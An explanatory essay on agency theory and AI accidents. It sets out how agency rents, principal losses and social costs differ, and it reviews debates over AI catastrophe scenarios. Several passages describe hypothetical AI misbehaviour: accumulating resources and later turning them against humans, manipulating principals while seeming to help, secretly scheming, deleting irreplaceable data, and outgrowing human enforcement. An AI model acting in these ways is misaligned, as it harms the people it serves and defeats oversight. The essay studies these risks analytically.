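# What AI accidents cost the principal and what they cost society

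## What is an agency rent, and whose loss does it measure?

Agency theory is the branch of economics that studies delegation. A principal, such as a shareholder or a property owner, engages an agent to do a task. The two rarely want exactly the same thing, and the principal seldom sees everything the agent does, so delegation tends to cost the principal more than the work alone would. Economists have studied that extra cost since the 1970s, mostly for employees, managers, contractors and insurance buyers. Lawyers and computer scientists now apply the theory to AI agents, which are software systems that plan and carry out tasks for someone with little supervision.

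An AI agent can also cause an accident, meaning harm from its action that the principal neither intended nor foresaw. Some of that harm may fall on the principal and some on third parties, who are neither principal nor agent. In agency theory, the agency rent is an established measure of part of what the principal gives up. Participants in one dispute over AI risk used it to gauge how bad a catastrophe would be. The rent covers much less than that use suggests, and its derivation shows why.

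### Hidden action and the bonus

Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, trace the difficulty of delegation to conflicting objectives combined with information that only one side holds. The agent may know something about its own costs that the principal does not, or it may take an action that the principal cannot observe. The second case, which economists call hidden action or moral hazard, is the relevant one for accidents because they come from what an agent does.

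Their simplest model of hidden action has one task, which can succeed or fail. The agent either makes an effort, at a cost c to itself, or makes none. The task succeeds with probability p₁ if the agent makes an effort and with a lower probability p₀ if it does not. The principal sees only the result. Because luck also affects the result, a failure does not prove that the agent made no effort. If effort alone determined the result, the principal could infer the agent's effort from it and the problem would disappear. The principal makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and a court enforces the contract. Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average amounts and would pay nothing to avoid uncertainty.

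Suppose also that the agent owns nothing. The principal can then withhold pay but cannot collect a fine, a restriction that economists call limited liability. The cheapest contract that gets the agent to work pays nothing for failure and a bonus b for success. Working brings the agent p₁b − c on average, while idling brings p₀b, so the agent works only if

p₁b − c ≥ p₀b, which means b ≥ c/(p₁ − p₀).

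The principal offers the smallest bonus that satisfies this condition, c/(p₁ − p₀). Average pay is then p₁c/(p₁ − p₀), and after subtracting the cost of effort the agent keeps

p₀c/(p₁ − p₀).

This remainder is the agency rent. If the principal could watch the agent work, c would be enough to make it do the task. The agent receives more than c because the principal cannot see or control everything it does.

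Suppose a success is worth 100 to the principal, with p₁ = 0.8, p₀ = 0.5 and c = 6. The bonus is 6/(0.8 − 0.5) = 20, average pay is 0.8 × 20 = 16, and the rent is 16 − 6 = 10. The task yields 80 on average, of which the principal keeps 64. A principal who could observe effort would pay 6 and keep 74. The rent arises because an idle agent would still collect the bonus half the time, which is worth 10 and takes no effort, so the principal has to make working worth at least 10 after the cost of effort.

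### When competition removes the rent

Hidden action alone does not guarantee the agent a rent. Two writers who had applied agency theory to AI risk at first claimed that agents will get some rents when their interests diverge from the principal's and monitoring is imperfect. The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that competing agents should bid against one another until no rent remains. He pointed to a standard model in which the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the agent earns no rent. If rents appear only where agents face too little competition, he thought "monopoly rent" was a better name. The writers conceded the point and changed their text to say that AI agents *could* get some rents, and they described rents as consistent with the theory instead of inevitable. They still thought competition in practice was too weak to remove every rent. Dai continued to ask for a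 model in which imperfect monitoring produces a rent without the agent having some other advantage.

The limited-liability model comes close to what he asked for, and it also shows how far his objection applies. If the agent has enough savings to pay a fine, the contract can impose a fine of 10 for failure and pay a reward of 10 for success. The difference in pay between success and failure is still 20, so the agent still works, but average pay falls to 8 − 2 = 6, which equals the cost of effort and leaves no rent. Selling the project to the agent for 74 in advance has the same effect, since the agent then keeps whatever it produces. If the agent has savings of only 4, too little to cover the full fine, the rent falls from 10 to 6. Laffont and Martimort prove that, in general, hidden action costs the principal nothing when the agent is risk-neutral and able to pay.

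An agent without assets, however, keeps its rent of 10 in the example even though the principal already holds all the bargaining power. Underbidding doesn't remove the rent either. Suppose a rival offers to work for a bonus of 15. Effort would raise its average pay by only 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 but cost it 6, so it would idle once hired. That would leave the principal with 42.5 instead of 64, so a principal who understands the problem turns the offer down. Rivals could compete the rent away only by paying for the job in advance, and they have nothing to pay with. Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (2016), in *Moral Hazard*, list incentives against rents among the theory's main trade-offs when limited liability protects the agent.

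Dai's objection holds in one more case, and there the principal loses all the same. An agent that dislikes risk will not accept a wage that swings with luck unless the principal adds a premium. Laffont and Martimort show that such an agent, if the contract can also impose fines, ends up no better off than if it had refused the job. It earns no rent. The principal nevertheless pays the premium, which for a particular form of risk aversion comes to

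r c² p₁(1 − p₁) / 2(p₁ − p₀)²,

where r measures the agent's dislike of risk. With the numbers above and r = 0.05 this is 1.6. The principal is out 1.6, and the money only makes up to the agent for bearing a risk that the principal could have borne for nothing.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to software. An AI agent usually owns nothing that a court could seize, so it belongs with the agents who cannot pay. But the model also applies only to an agent that dislikes effort and wants its bonus. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, observe that a principal who wants to realign an AI agent's incentives must either understand what "motivates" it or assume that it responds as people do. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentive design will work well on systems whose decisions nobody can interpret. If an AI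 agent does collect a rent, it is most likely computing time or freedom of action that the agent uses for purposes other than the principal's, which would not appear in any wage record.

### The rent is a transfer

In the original example, hidden action costs the principal 10 and brings the agent 10. Together they still have 74, which is the task's yield of 80 minus the effort cost of 6. Such a payment is a transfer, which moves a loss from one party to another without changing the total. US regulatory analysis treats higher wages the same way. Equitable Growth's *Proposed update to federal cost-benefit analysis guidelines* (2023) includes a federal rule whose "benefits" were higher wages paid by employers to employees, and notes that such payments count as transfers, which the analysis reports separately.

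The convention is a simplification. *Wealth, Schmealth, Welfare, and Schmelfare* (Hemel, 2025) points out that redistribution can reduce a society's wealth, and that the traditional cost-benefit test ignores this deadweight loss. A similar loss arises when the principal changes its behaviour to avoid paying the rent.

Suppose an idle agent would succeed 60% of the time instead of 50%. Success is now weaker evidence of effort, so the bonus needed to induce work rises to 30. The principal would keep 80 − 24 = 56 by paying it. It would keep 60 by paying nothing and letting the agent idle, so it does that, although effort would add 20 to average output at a cost of 6. The two parties together get 60 instead of the 74 they could have shared, and the principal bears the whole loss of 14. The rent is now zero, so using it to measure the damage would miss this loss entirely.

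Supervision can have the same effect. If p₀ is again 0.5, the principal can spend 4 on reviewing the agent's activity logs, which reveal its effort exactly. The principal then pays 6 for the work and keeps 70, up from 64. A principal that considers only its own payoff will therefore pay for the review, even though the joint surplus falls from 74 to 70 because the review uses up real resources and the rent did not.

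### A bystander enters

If each time the agent carries out the task there is also a 1% chance that it does 200 of damage to the property of a stranger who has no part in the contract, the stranger's expected loss is 2. The derivation above doesn't change, so the bonus is still 20, the rent 10 and the principal's share 64. The combined payoff of all three falls to 72, but the expected cost of 2 is not in the contract because neither of the people who wrote it will pay it.

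The rent is still 10 even if the stranger could lose 10,000 with the same probability. The expected loss is then 100, more than the entire surplus of 74, so society would be better off if nobody ran the task. The principal still gains 64 and the agent 10 from running it.

Economists call the stranger's loss an external cost, meaning a cost that an activity imposes on third parties and that the person who decides on the activity does not bear. Helbling's *Externalities*, an introductory article for the International Monetary Fund, uses the standard example of a polluter that weighs its own costs and ignores those of the homeowner near the smokestack. Jean-Jacques Laffont, who co-wrote the contract-theory text, formally defined an externality in the *New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* as, in the Cato Institute's report, an indirect effect on third parties that does "not work through the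 price system". A translator who loses customers to a cheaper AI service suffers a real loss, but this definition excludes it because it comes through prices. The customers gain from the same change, whereas damage to a bystander's property brings no such offsetting gain.

Helbling also describes moral hazard as a form of externality, because one party benefits from a choice while another bears the consequences. In this sense, an employee's idleness imposes an externality on the employer. This usage is reasonable, and it is one source of the confusion between the two subjects. External cost, as defined here, excludes the employer's loss because the employer is the principal and chose to delegate.

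### Five quantities

The agent's rent is one of five amounts that people tend to confuse. The second is agency cost, which Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on bonding, and a "residual loss". The agent spends on bonding to guarantee that it will not harm the principal, or that the principal will receive compensation if it does. The residual loss is the money value of what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best.

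A footnote extends their definition of monitoring to pay policies and operating rules, so the 10 of extra pay in the example counts as monitoring, as does the 4 for reviewing logs. The 14 lost when the principal gives up on effort is residual loss. Agency cost in this sense is therefore broader than the rent and includes real waste as well as transfers. It still excludes the stranger's losses, because it counts only items that belong to the two parties to the contract.

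The principal's loss is everything the principal ends up bearing, including compensation and fines it pays, minus what insurers and others pay it. Agency cost, by contrast, includes money the agent spends on bonding, even when the principal doesn't bear it, and excludes losses from accidents that would have happened even if the principal had done the job itself.

The total social cost is the sum of the losses of everyone affected, including the principal, with gains counted as negative losses. The gap between this total and the principal's loss is the net loss of everyone else.

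The table compares the amounts across variants of the example. Losses are relative to a benchmark in which the principal observes effort and no accident can happen, so the principal has 74 and the agent and the stranger each have zero. All entries are averages.

| Situation | Agent's rent | Principal's loss | External cost | Total social cost | The gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus contract, no accident | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
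| Log review replaces the bonus | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stranger loses 200 with probability 1% | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | −8 |
| Same accident, principal compensates in full | 10 | 12 | 0 | 2 | −10 |
| Stranger loses 10,000 with probability 1% | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Principal loses 5,000 of its own with probability 1% | 10 | 60 | 0 | 50 | −10 |

The gap can be negative because "everyone else" includes the agent, whose gain counts. When accidents are small and rents are large, the principal's loss exceeds the harm to society. Compensation shifts the stranger's loss of 2 to the principal but doesn't change the total, because it is a transfer.

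Total social cost is a sum over people, so counting the agent's gain is natural for a human employee but less so for a program. If only the software receives the rent, the 10 no longer counts as a gain, the total in the first row becomes 10, and the gap in every row equals the external cost. If the rent instead reaches the company that supplies the AI agent, for example as fees for computing time the task did not need, it is again a transfer between people. Anyone estimating what AI agents cost society has to establish who receives the rents before treating them as harmless.

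### Ruin without a rent

The last row of the table is closest to an AI accident that hurts the principal. Suppose an agent told to free storage space deletes the only copy of a company's customer records. The company loses 5,000, perhaps enough to close it, while the agent gains its usual bonus or nothing. The agent's average rent is still 10 when the accident is taken into account, because the rent depends on effort costs and success probabilities, and the records affect neither.

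An accident destroys value, and the loss can exceed whatever the agent gains, whereas a thief ends up with what the victim loses. So even the principal's own loss is not strictly a rent. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, uses separate terms for the two. Agents earn "agency rents" when the principal and other possible agents cannot see everything they know and do. "Agency failure" occurs when the principal gets less of what it wants, even if the agent earns no more. Calling a ruinous accident a case of enormous agency rents implies that the agent became enormously rich from it. An AI system does end up with great resources in some imagined catastrophes, but not in the deleted-records case.

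### Who is the principal?

AI agents seldom have a single, clearly identified principal, though the discussion so far has assumed that they do. Gabison and Xian describe a market in which model suppliers provide the underlying language model, agent suppliers build products on it, and users delegate tasks to those products. Their definition of the principal, "the human or company" that delegates to the AI agent, could fit several of these. Kolt starts with the user who sets the goal and asks who should be liable when harm occurs. In the abstract of a 2023 paper, which one of them quotes in a comment on Hanson's post, Phelps and Ranson deny that designers and agents correspond one to one.

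The law does not settle the matter either. Kolt quotes the standard American restatement of agency law, which requires one person to agree that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other to consent. Gabison and Xian doubt that a present-day AI agent can consent in this sense, and they report that scholars have therefore argued for treating its failures as product defects. Product liability and vicarious liability can make different parties pay. Under product liability, anyone harmed can bring a claim against any firm along the supply chain, whereas vicarious liability falls on the party that directs the agent, for what the agent does within its assigned role, provided that party had enough control.

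The choice of principal also changes the size of the gap between the principal's loss and the total social cost. Suppose a traveller asks a booking agent to rearrange a trip. A travel company deploys the agent, which runs on a developer's model. The agent sends so many requests to a small hotel's reservation system that the system fails for a week. The traveller loses 300, the travel company 500, the developer 200 and the hotel 1,000, for a total social cost of 2,000. The gap is 1,700 if the traveller is the principal, 1,500 if the travel company is, and 1,800 if the developer is. If all three together count as the principal, it is 1,000. If a court then orders the developer to pay the hotel 600, the total social cost is still 2,000, but the gap falls to 1,200 with the developer as principal and stays at 1,700 with the traveller as principal.

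A company's loss can be divided further among the people who bear it. Jensen and Meckling treat shareholders as the principals of the managers who run the firm, and they insist that the firm itself is a legal fiction that connects contracts among individuals. If shareholders bear 350 of the travel company's loss of 500 and its lenders and staff bear the other 150, then treating the shareholders as the principal raises the gap from 1,500 to 1,650. Software can also delegate to other software. Gabison and Xian describe systems in which a coordinating agent assigns parts of a task to other agents. The coordinating agent acts as the principal in that relationship, but it has no money to lose, so any loss falls on a person or firm.

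The people whose losses make up the gap differ in how able they were to bargain over the risk. The traveller dealt with the travel company and, if aware of the risk, could have asked for a lower price or gone elsewhere. According to Helbling, such bargaining requires clear property rights, low transaction costs, and no uncertainty or private information about what is being traded. The last condition fails if the traveller cannot tell a careful agent from a careless one. The hotel met only the first condition, because it did not know the agent existed until its reservation system stopped working.

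## Does the distinction matter when the accident also ruins the principal?

In the booking example, the hotel loses more than the traveller who set the agent to work. In the worst AI accidents people imagine, the traveller, the developer and the hotel would all lose everything at once, so it may seem pointless to distinguish between their losses. Carlier and Davidson (2020) took roughly that view in a footnote to *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, as part of a dispute over whether agency theory leaves room for an AI catastrophe at all.

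### Hanson's argument from scale

The dispute began with AI researcher Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which describes a catastrophe scenario that does not start with a sudden takeover by one malicious machine. In the first half of the scenario, machine learning makes people far better at reaching goals they can measure. Companies pursue profit and police forces pursue fewer complaints, and over time these measures diverge from what people wanted. In the second half, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, until a series of linked failures leaves humans unable to regain control.

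Hanson saw this as an agency problem. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* he argued that agents' rents and agency failures, meaning what people lose compared with having a perfect agent, should both grow roughly in proportion to the value of the activity. People would then keep gaining as AI improves. He read Christiano's scenario as requiring rents and failures to grow so much faster than value that people end up worse off than before, and he knew of nothing in the academic literature that supported this.

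The bonus contract from the previous section behaves as he describes. If a success is worth 200 instead of 100 and effort costs 12 instead of 6, the rent rises from 10 to 20 and the principal keeps 128 instead of 64. If only the value of success doubles, the rent stays at 10.

Hanson also listed factors that economists have found make agency harder, including hidden actions, noisy results, impatience, and agents who are hard to replace or who coordinate with one another, but not intelligence. He noted that economists usually assume agents reason perfectly, yet their models still yield modest rents for agents. He asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers. It is far from obvious that cleverer advisers would leave the child worse off on average, and Hanson suspected they would leave the child better off.

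However, economists usually assume that the principal is also perfectly rational. A principal who understands the contract can always refuse it, so on average delegation never leaves them worse off than having no agent. One commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that such a model cannot represent an AI system that makes people worse off. Modest losses in these models are therefore weak evidence about principals who misjudge their agents.

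Hanson replied that economists have some models of a limited principal facing a perfectly rational agent, and that these show no huge extra rents. When a reader asked for examples, Hanson linked three works. The reader answered that in all of them either the agent is the limited party or both sides are equally limited. That is certainly true of one of the three, Chen and Zhao's *Solution Concepts of Principal-Agent Models with Unawareness of Actions* (2013), which studies an employee who may not know, for instance, that the employer could provide a poor retirement plan. Chen and Zhao describe the employer as "omniscient" and expressly exclude the case of a principal who is unaware of something.

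Carlier and Davidson searched for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent, and consulted several contract theorists. They found only two papers. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that economists could certainly write more, but have rarely needed to for the questions they study. Carlier and Davidson did not explain how they searched, so their count is hard to check. Still, Hanson's critics did not get the counterexample they asked for.

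### A loss that comes after the task

Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario did not require extremely high rents. Ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer, and humans, who had been the only great power, would then have a competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which in his view makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Without conflict, humans would probably be wealthier and lose only part of their share of influence over the future, but they could lose much more if conflict broke out.

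The harm in this scenario has two stages. AI agents collect rents while they do their assigned work, and later they use what they have collected. Carlier and Davidson compare this to an employee who buys a gun with her earnings and shoots her employer. The killing is terrible for the employer, but it isn't part of the agency rent, which concerns matters such as whether she worked or shirked. Agency theory can help estimate how much an agent earns, but it doesn't cover what the agent does with the money. Hanson's evidence that rents are modest therefore doesn't count against Christiano's scenario.

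The size of the rents still matters, because an AI system that keeps nothing has nothing to use later. Hanson and Christiano agreed on this. Hanson compared AI systems to slaves, whose earnings above subsistence mostly went to their owners, and Christiano thought that computers would not become rich merely by becoming smarter. Carlier and Davidson added that a system switched off after each task may be unable to carry rents forward. They expected rents to rise if AI agents take on more complex tasks that are harder to monitor, and to fall if cheap copying makes the agents compete. They left the net effect open.

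Hanson did not accept that the scenario was only about relative wealth. He told Christiano that machines that appear to help people while manipulating them are an agency problem. He has a good case for the first half of the scenario, in which Christiano imagines investors who want to do good and whose advisers persuade them that they have succeeded. Those investors suffer what Hanson calls agency failure, and it happens during the delegated task itself.

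The loss of influence, by contrast, would also affect people who never used an AI system. Their share of influence would shrink along with everyone else's, so even a complete count of one principal's losses would leave out most of the total loss.

### An accident during the task

Carlier and Davidson also examined an older scenario, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The researcher Ben Garfinkel calls this class of risks "accidents". In his account, a single AI system quickly becomes far more capable than any other system or any human. Researchers give it a simple goal, and it pursues the goal in a way contrary to what they meant. In the extreme case, this derails civilisation.

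Their example comes from a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Someone asks a machine to counter the acidification of the oceans caused by rising carbon dioxide. The machine develops a catalyst that sets off a very fast reaction between ocean and atmosphere and restores the water's earlier acidity. The reaction also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air, and people slowly suffocate.

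In this scenario, the disaster happens while the agent is doing what its principal asked, with no second stage. Carlier and Davidson therefore think agency rents measure the damage better here than in Christiano's scenario, and they conclude that the rents would be very high. "Rent" is still the wrong word, because nobody receives the missing oxygen, but their argument works just as well if it refers to the principal's loss instead.

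Carlier and Davidson acknowledge in a footnote that using rents has a limitation, because rents are the cost to the principal, whereas the accident has costs for all humanity. They judge that this difference "isn't especially important", since the outcome is already catastrophic for the principal, and the principal's catastrophe is what might be in tension with agency theory. They still ask readers to keep in mind that the total costs go beyond agency rents, as they do in Christiano's scenario.

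### When one victim is enough

If agency theory implied that principals never suffer more than modest losses, the suffocation of one principal would contradict it, and the deaths of eight billion other people would not strengthen the contradiction. Carlier and Davidson were therefore right to set the other victims aside when asking whether the accident scenario conflicts with the theory.

The distinction between the principal's loss and society's loss still matters when an AI accident also ruins the principal. A principal who cares only about their own survival loses as much in an accident that kills only them as in one that kills everybody, so their own loss gives them no reason to spend more on preventing the second accident than the first.

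The decision whether to deploy goes wrong in a similar way. Suppose the principal gains B from using the system, and an accident with probability q would cost the principal L and everyone else E. A principal who counts only their own losses deploys whenever B > qL. Society gains only if B > q(L + E). The two disagree whenever

B/(L + E) < q < B/L.

If everyone on Earth would lose as much as the principal, the upper limit is about eight billion times the lower one. Leaving out other people's losses also leads the principal to spend too little on precaution.

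Sharing in the ruin restrains the principal somewhat. Few people would run a machine they thought had an even chance of killing them, and most care about some of the others who would die. The disagreement is therefore about risks small enough for the principal to accept personally. People accept small risks to their own lives whenever they drive, but it may be unreasonable to impose a risk of the same size on the whole world.

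A principal who does not know the accident is possible treats q as zero. Neither L nor E then affects the choice, so in the pure accident scenario the gap does not distort the principal's decision. The gap still matters to a government or research funder deciding how much effort to put into looking for dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

Measures centred on the principal are still in use. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) defines agency loss as the gap between the outcome the principal intended and what the system does. The paper applies the idea to "scheming", in which AI agents secretly pursue their own goals. By that definition, harm to a bystander counts as agency loss only if the principal intended the bystander to be safe.

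### Taking the risk knowingly

In another footnote, Carlier and Davidson described a version of the accident that they called perhaps more realistic. The principal knows that the agent might do something catastrophic, but not what. Under competitive pressure, "maybe in a time of war", delegating could still benefit the principal in expectation while leaving humanity worse off. They suspected that economic models would confirm this if the competition were strong enough. They added that such models would be about external costs and would belong more to public economics than to agency theory.

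For example, suppose two rival firms can each deploy a risky AI system. If only one deploys, it takes business worth 30 from the other. If both deploy, neither takes any business. Each deployment also creates a risk of an accident, with an expected cost of 10 to each firm and 200 to the rest of society combined.

| Who deploys | First firm's payoff | Second firm's payoff | Everyone else's payoff |
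|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First firm only | 20 | −40 | −200 |
| Second firm only | −40 | 20 | −200 |
| Both | −20 | −20 | −400 |

Each firm does better by deploying, whether or not its rival does. If the rival holds back, deploying brings a gain of 20 instead of nothing, and if the rival deploys, deploying too limits the loss to 20 instead of 40. Both therefore deploy and end up worse off than if neither had, even though each counted its own share of the accident in full and judged the risk correctly. Each firm bears only 20 of the total social cost of 440. This can happen even if the agents earn no rent, so the problem would not show up in an agency-theory analysis.

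Christiano had made a related point about Hanson's young monarch. He argued that the child is worse off when the king next door acquires much smarter advisers, because the child must then hand more and more decisions to their own advisers to keep up. Hanson asked for a concrete model in which smarter agents make both competitors worse off. The two-firm example doesn't fully meet that request, because its result depends on the accident risk and the competition for business, not on how smart the agents are.

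### Why unawareness models assume the accident

Economists call a principal unaware of an action if it has never occurred to them, which differs from considering it unlikely. Carlier and Davidson think the accident scenario depends on such unawareness. Most principal-agent models leave it out, because economists normally assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. A finding that rents are modest in those models is therefore weak evidence about principals who overlook a catastrophic action.

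The missing action is easy to add to the bonus example. Suppose the agent has a trick that guarantees success and costs it 1, but later destroys 500 worth of the principal's property. The principal has never thought of the trick and offers the usual bonus of 20. Working or idling would bring the agent 10, while the trick brings 20 − 1 = 19, so the agent uses it. The principal ends up with 100 − 20 − 500 = −420. A principal who knew about the trick would see that any bonus above 2 would lead the agent to use it, and that a bonus of 2 or less would not induce work. They would pay no bonus, let the agent idle and keep 50.

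Both the accident and its size follow directly from the model's assumptions. Changing the 500 to 5 or 5 million would not change the agent's behavior. The economist Daniel Garrett made this point to Carlier and Davidson about a variant of Russell's example in which the machine's task is to reduce carbon dioxide. If the principal thinks only of capturing the carbon and overlooks a chemical reaction that would indirectly kill everyone, "she could end up providing incentives to kill everyone". Garrett thought economists might have paid the matter little attention because the conclusion is so immediate. He warned against taking the literature to mean that such incentives cannot arise.

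A few economists have modelled unawareness formally. Zhao (2008), in *Moral Hazard With Unawareness*, allows either party to be unaware of some of its own or the other's actions, so either may be surprised after signing the contract. He also finds that awareness is not always valuable. Carlier and Davidson discuss a model in which a worker can improve short-run results at the expense of the employer's future benefit, and the unsuspecting employer suffers for it. They think this outcome followed directly from the model's assumptions. More often, economists make the agent the unaware party. Von Thadden and Zhao (2012), for example, ask when a principal should leave an agent unaware of what the agent could do.

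People disagree about whether a principal will overlook something that leads to a catastrophic AI accident. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, whom Carlier and Davidson quote, thinks simple terms in a system's objective can easily prevent harmful actions. If he built a very capable system on that principle, he could not use any agency model to find out whether his terms covered every case. A modeller would also have to guess which actions the system could take, because nobody knows.

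Hanson objected that he had not claimed the agency literature is strong evidence against high rents. He had written in the original post that "the burden of 'proof' (really argument)" lies with those who think AI is radically different from the cases economists have studied. That is a more modest claim, and the lack of a suitable model does not refute it.

He also rejected the idea that unawareness models are useless because their conclusions follow quickly, noting that supply and demand is a simple model too and economists use it constantly. He argued that ordinary agency relations must contain plenty of unawareness, and that economists would have had good reason to model it if models without it failed to explain a large share of real agency problems. He concluded that his critics must either claim that unawareness about AI differs in kind or scale from the ordinary sort, or accept that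 modelling it would be a real contribution. Carlier and Davidson granted that the accident scenario involves unawareness on a very different scale, and that this departure from past experience counts against the scenario. They added that this difference in scale follows fairly naturally if one assumes a sudden and massive gap in intelligence.

More recent work supports Hanson on the usefulness of such models. *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2023) studies a principal who does not know all the options and an agent who does. In one application, a purchasing manager chooses products for an employer. Suppose products lie on a scale from 0 to 1. The best choice depends on equally likely circumstances that only the manager learns, and the manager always prefers a product 0.1 higher on the scale than the employer does. An employer who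 knew every product would let the manager choose any product up to 0.8.

If the employer knows none of the products near 0.8, Auster and Pavoni's formula implies that the manager should hide everything between about 0.72 and 0.88 and reveal the rest. The employer would like to set the limit at 0.8 but must choose between 0.72 and 0.88. These are equally far from 0.8, so the employer is just willing to permit 0.88. Measured by the average squared distance from the product each prefers, the employer's loss rises by about a tenth and the manager's falls by about two-thirds. The manager gains most by hiding moderate options and revealing an extreme one. Auster and Pavoni also report survey evidence from about 1,400 Italian retail investors. Advisers offered less knowledgeable investors fewer products, and those investors perceived their options as more extreme.

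The employer's loss stays small in this model because the contract lists what the manager may do. Auster and Pavoni note that a contract listing only forbidden actions would leave the principal exposed to anything they had not anticipated. The instruction in Russell's example has this weakness because nobody thought to forbid using up the oxygen. A list of permitted actions would have prevented the disaster if the machine had kept to it, but economists assume that the agent will keep to the list. Carlier and Davidson make the same criticism of using delegation models to study whether people could confine an AI system. The model also includes payoffs for only two parties, so a harmful product that suited both the employer and the manager would count as a success.

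*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, proposes the theory of incomplete contracts as a guide to AI alignment. Economists and lawyers have long studied contracts that don't cover everything that may happen, and the paper draws parallels between this problem and the difficulty of specifying what an AI system should do.

### When nobody can enforce the contract

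The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong raised a different objection to Hanson's argument. He argued that economists study agents in places where courts, police and rivals punish serious misconduct, whereas AI agents might become too powerful for such institutions to restrain. He answered the example of the young monarch with real ones, such as Edward V of England, whose protector, Richard III, deposed him and probably had him killed. But advisers have also overthrown adult rulers, and as a reader objected, Armstrong's list does not show whether children lose their thrones more often.

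Carlier and Davidson accept that most agency models assume enforceable contracts. They think this assumption holds if AI systems are about as clever as people, or if powerful AI systems help to enforce the contracts, but fails if AI systems very quickly become much more powerful than human institutions. Economists have studied contracts that need no court because both sides want to keep dealing with each other. Carlier and Davidson doubt that such contracts would help, since an AI system that the police and military cannot restrain would have little to gain from continuing to deal with humans.

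Another reader thought Armstrong had taken the word "contract" too literally. People delegate to computers by writing software, so the equivalent of the contract is whatever goal the designers have made the system pursue, and no court needs to enforce it. This reply works only if the designers got the goal right. In Russell's example, the machine follows its instructions exactly, so perfect enforcement would not have saved anyone.

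Carlier and Davidson also argued that if people could not enforce contracts with AI systems, they would promptly notice and stop using them. They concluded that wherever people do use AI, contracts should be enforceable. A reader called this plausible but debatable. The argument assumes that the first failures are small enough to learn from, and that the systems will not wait until they are strong before misbehaving. People might also knowingly keep using AI they did not fully control because they gained more than they lost. The reader listed "externalities", such as harm to future generations, among the ways this could still end in catastrophe. A company has reason to stop using an agent it cannot control when the agent harms the company, but it lacks that reason when the agent makes it money and harms only strangers, unless the strangers can make it pay.

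## How large can the principal's own loss become?

When the principal is a company, courts can make it pay for the harm it does to strangers, and their loss then becomes its own. The principal's loss can therefore grow with the damage, but only until the company has nothing left to pay with.

### What an accident costs the company

Some costs arise without any lawsuit. The company loses whatever property or data the accident destroys, and it pays people to find and repair the fault. It also loses the profit on sales it would have made while the system is off. This is less than the lost revenue if the company can cut its spending at the same time, but AI developers may find such cuts hard to make. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has agreed to spend a total of $252 billion on cloud computing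 from Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage".

Other costs depend on whether victims sue, regulators impose fines or customers leave. According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic tells investors that harmful use of its models could lead to liability costs and the loss of customers and revenue. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* also lists tighter regulation, higher security costs and slower deployment as possible consequences.

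Lost market value already reflects these costs, so adding it to them would count them twice. Suppose investors learn that an accident will cost a company 25 in repairs, 40 in lost profit, 30 in compensation and 5 in fines. The company's market value should then fall by about 100. If it falls by 150, investors may expect further losses, or they may have learned from the accident that the product was never as good as they thought. In the second case, the accident revealed the extra loss of 50 but did not cause it.

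Several of these costs are transfers, which raise the principal's loss but not the total social cost.

| Part of the principal's loss | What happens to the value | Does it add to total social cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to its own property | Nobody receives it | Yes |
| Repair and investigation | It pays for labour and materials | Yes |
| Lost profit | Rivals gain some of it if customers switch | Only the part that nobody gains |
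| Compensation | Victims receive it | No, apart from legal costs |
| Fines | The government receives them | No, apart from legal costs |
| Deaths of the decision-makers | Nobody receives anything | Yes |

### What a court can collect

Of these items, compensation does the most to make the principal's loss follow the losses of others. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the legal economist Shavell (1986) calls a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full amount for which a court has found it liable. He points out that a person can easily cause injuries or damage worth more than their assets and liability insurance combined, and so can firms.

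An uninsured injurer who is fully liable pays the smaller of the harm, h, and their assets, y, or min(h, y). Someone with $100,000 who does $500,000 of harm pays $100,000, the same as they would for $100,000 of harm. The victims bear the other $400,000. Shavell built a model of accidents around this limit because it weakens the injurer's reason to take care.

The same calculation works for a very large company. Suppose an AI developer is worth $800 billion after its debts, could turn all of that into cash, and is fully liable for an accident that costs it nothing beyond that liability. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

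| Harm to others | Developer's loss | Share the developer bears | The gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 100% | 0 |
| 800 | 800 | 100% | 0 |
| 5,000 | 800 | 16% | 4,200 |
| 50,000 | 800 | 1.6% | 49,200 |

The developer can lose no more than the $800 billion it is worth. It can bear all of an $80 billion harm and keep nine-tenths of its value, but it can bear at most 16% of a $5 trillion harm. Any harm beyond $800 billion falls on others.

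The victims would probably collect less than 16%, because a developer's market value consists largely of the profits investors expect in the future. If the accident drives customers away, much of that value disappears before a court can award it. Suppose the developer's value falls from $800 billion to $300 billion during the lawsuit. Victims of a $5 trillion harm can then collect at most $300 billion, or 6%, although the owners have lost the full $800 billion. If rivals gained the missing $500 billion, the social cost is still $5 trillion, and the gap between it and the owners' loss is $4.2 trillion, as before. If nobody gained it, the social cost rises to $5.5 trillion and the gap to $4.7 trillion.

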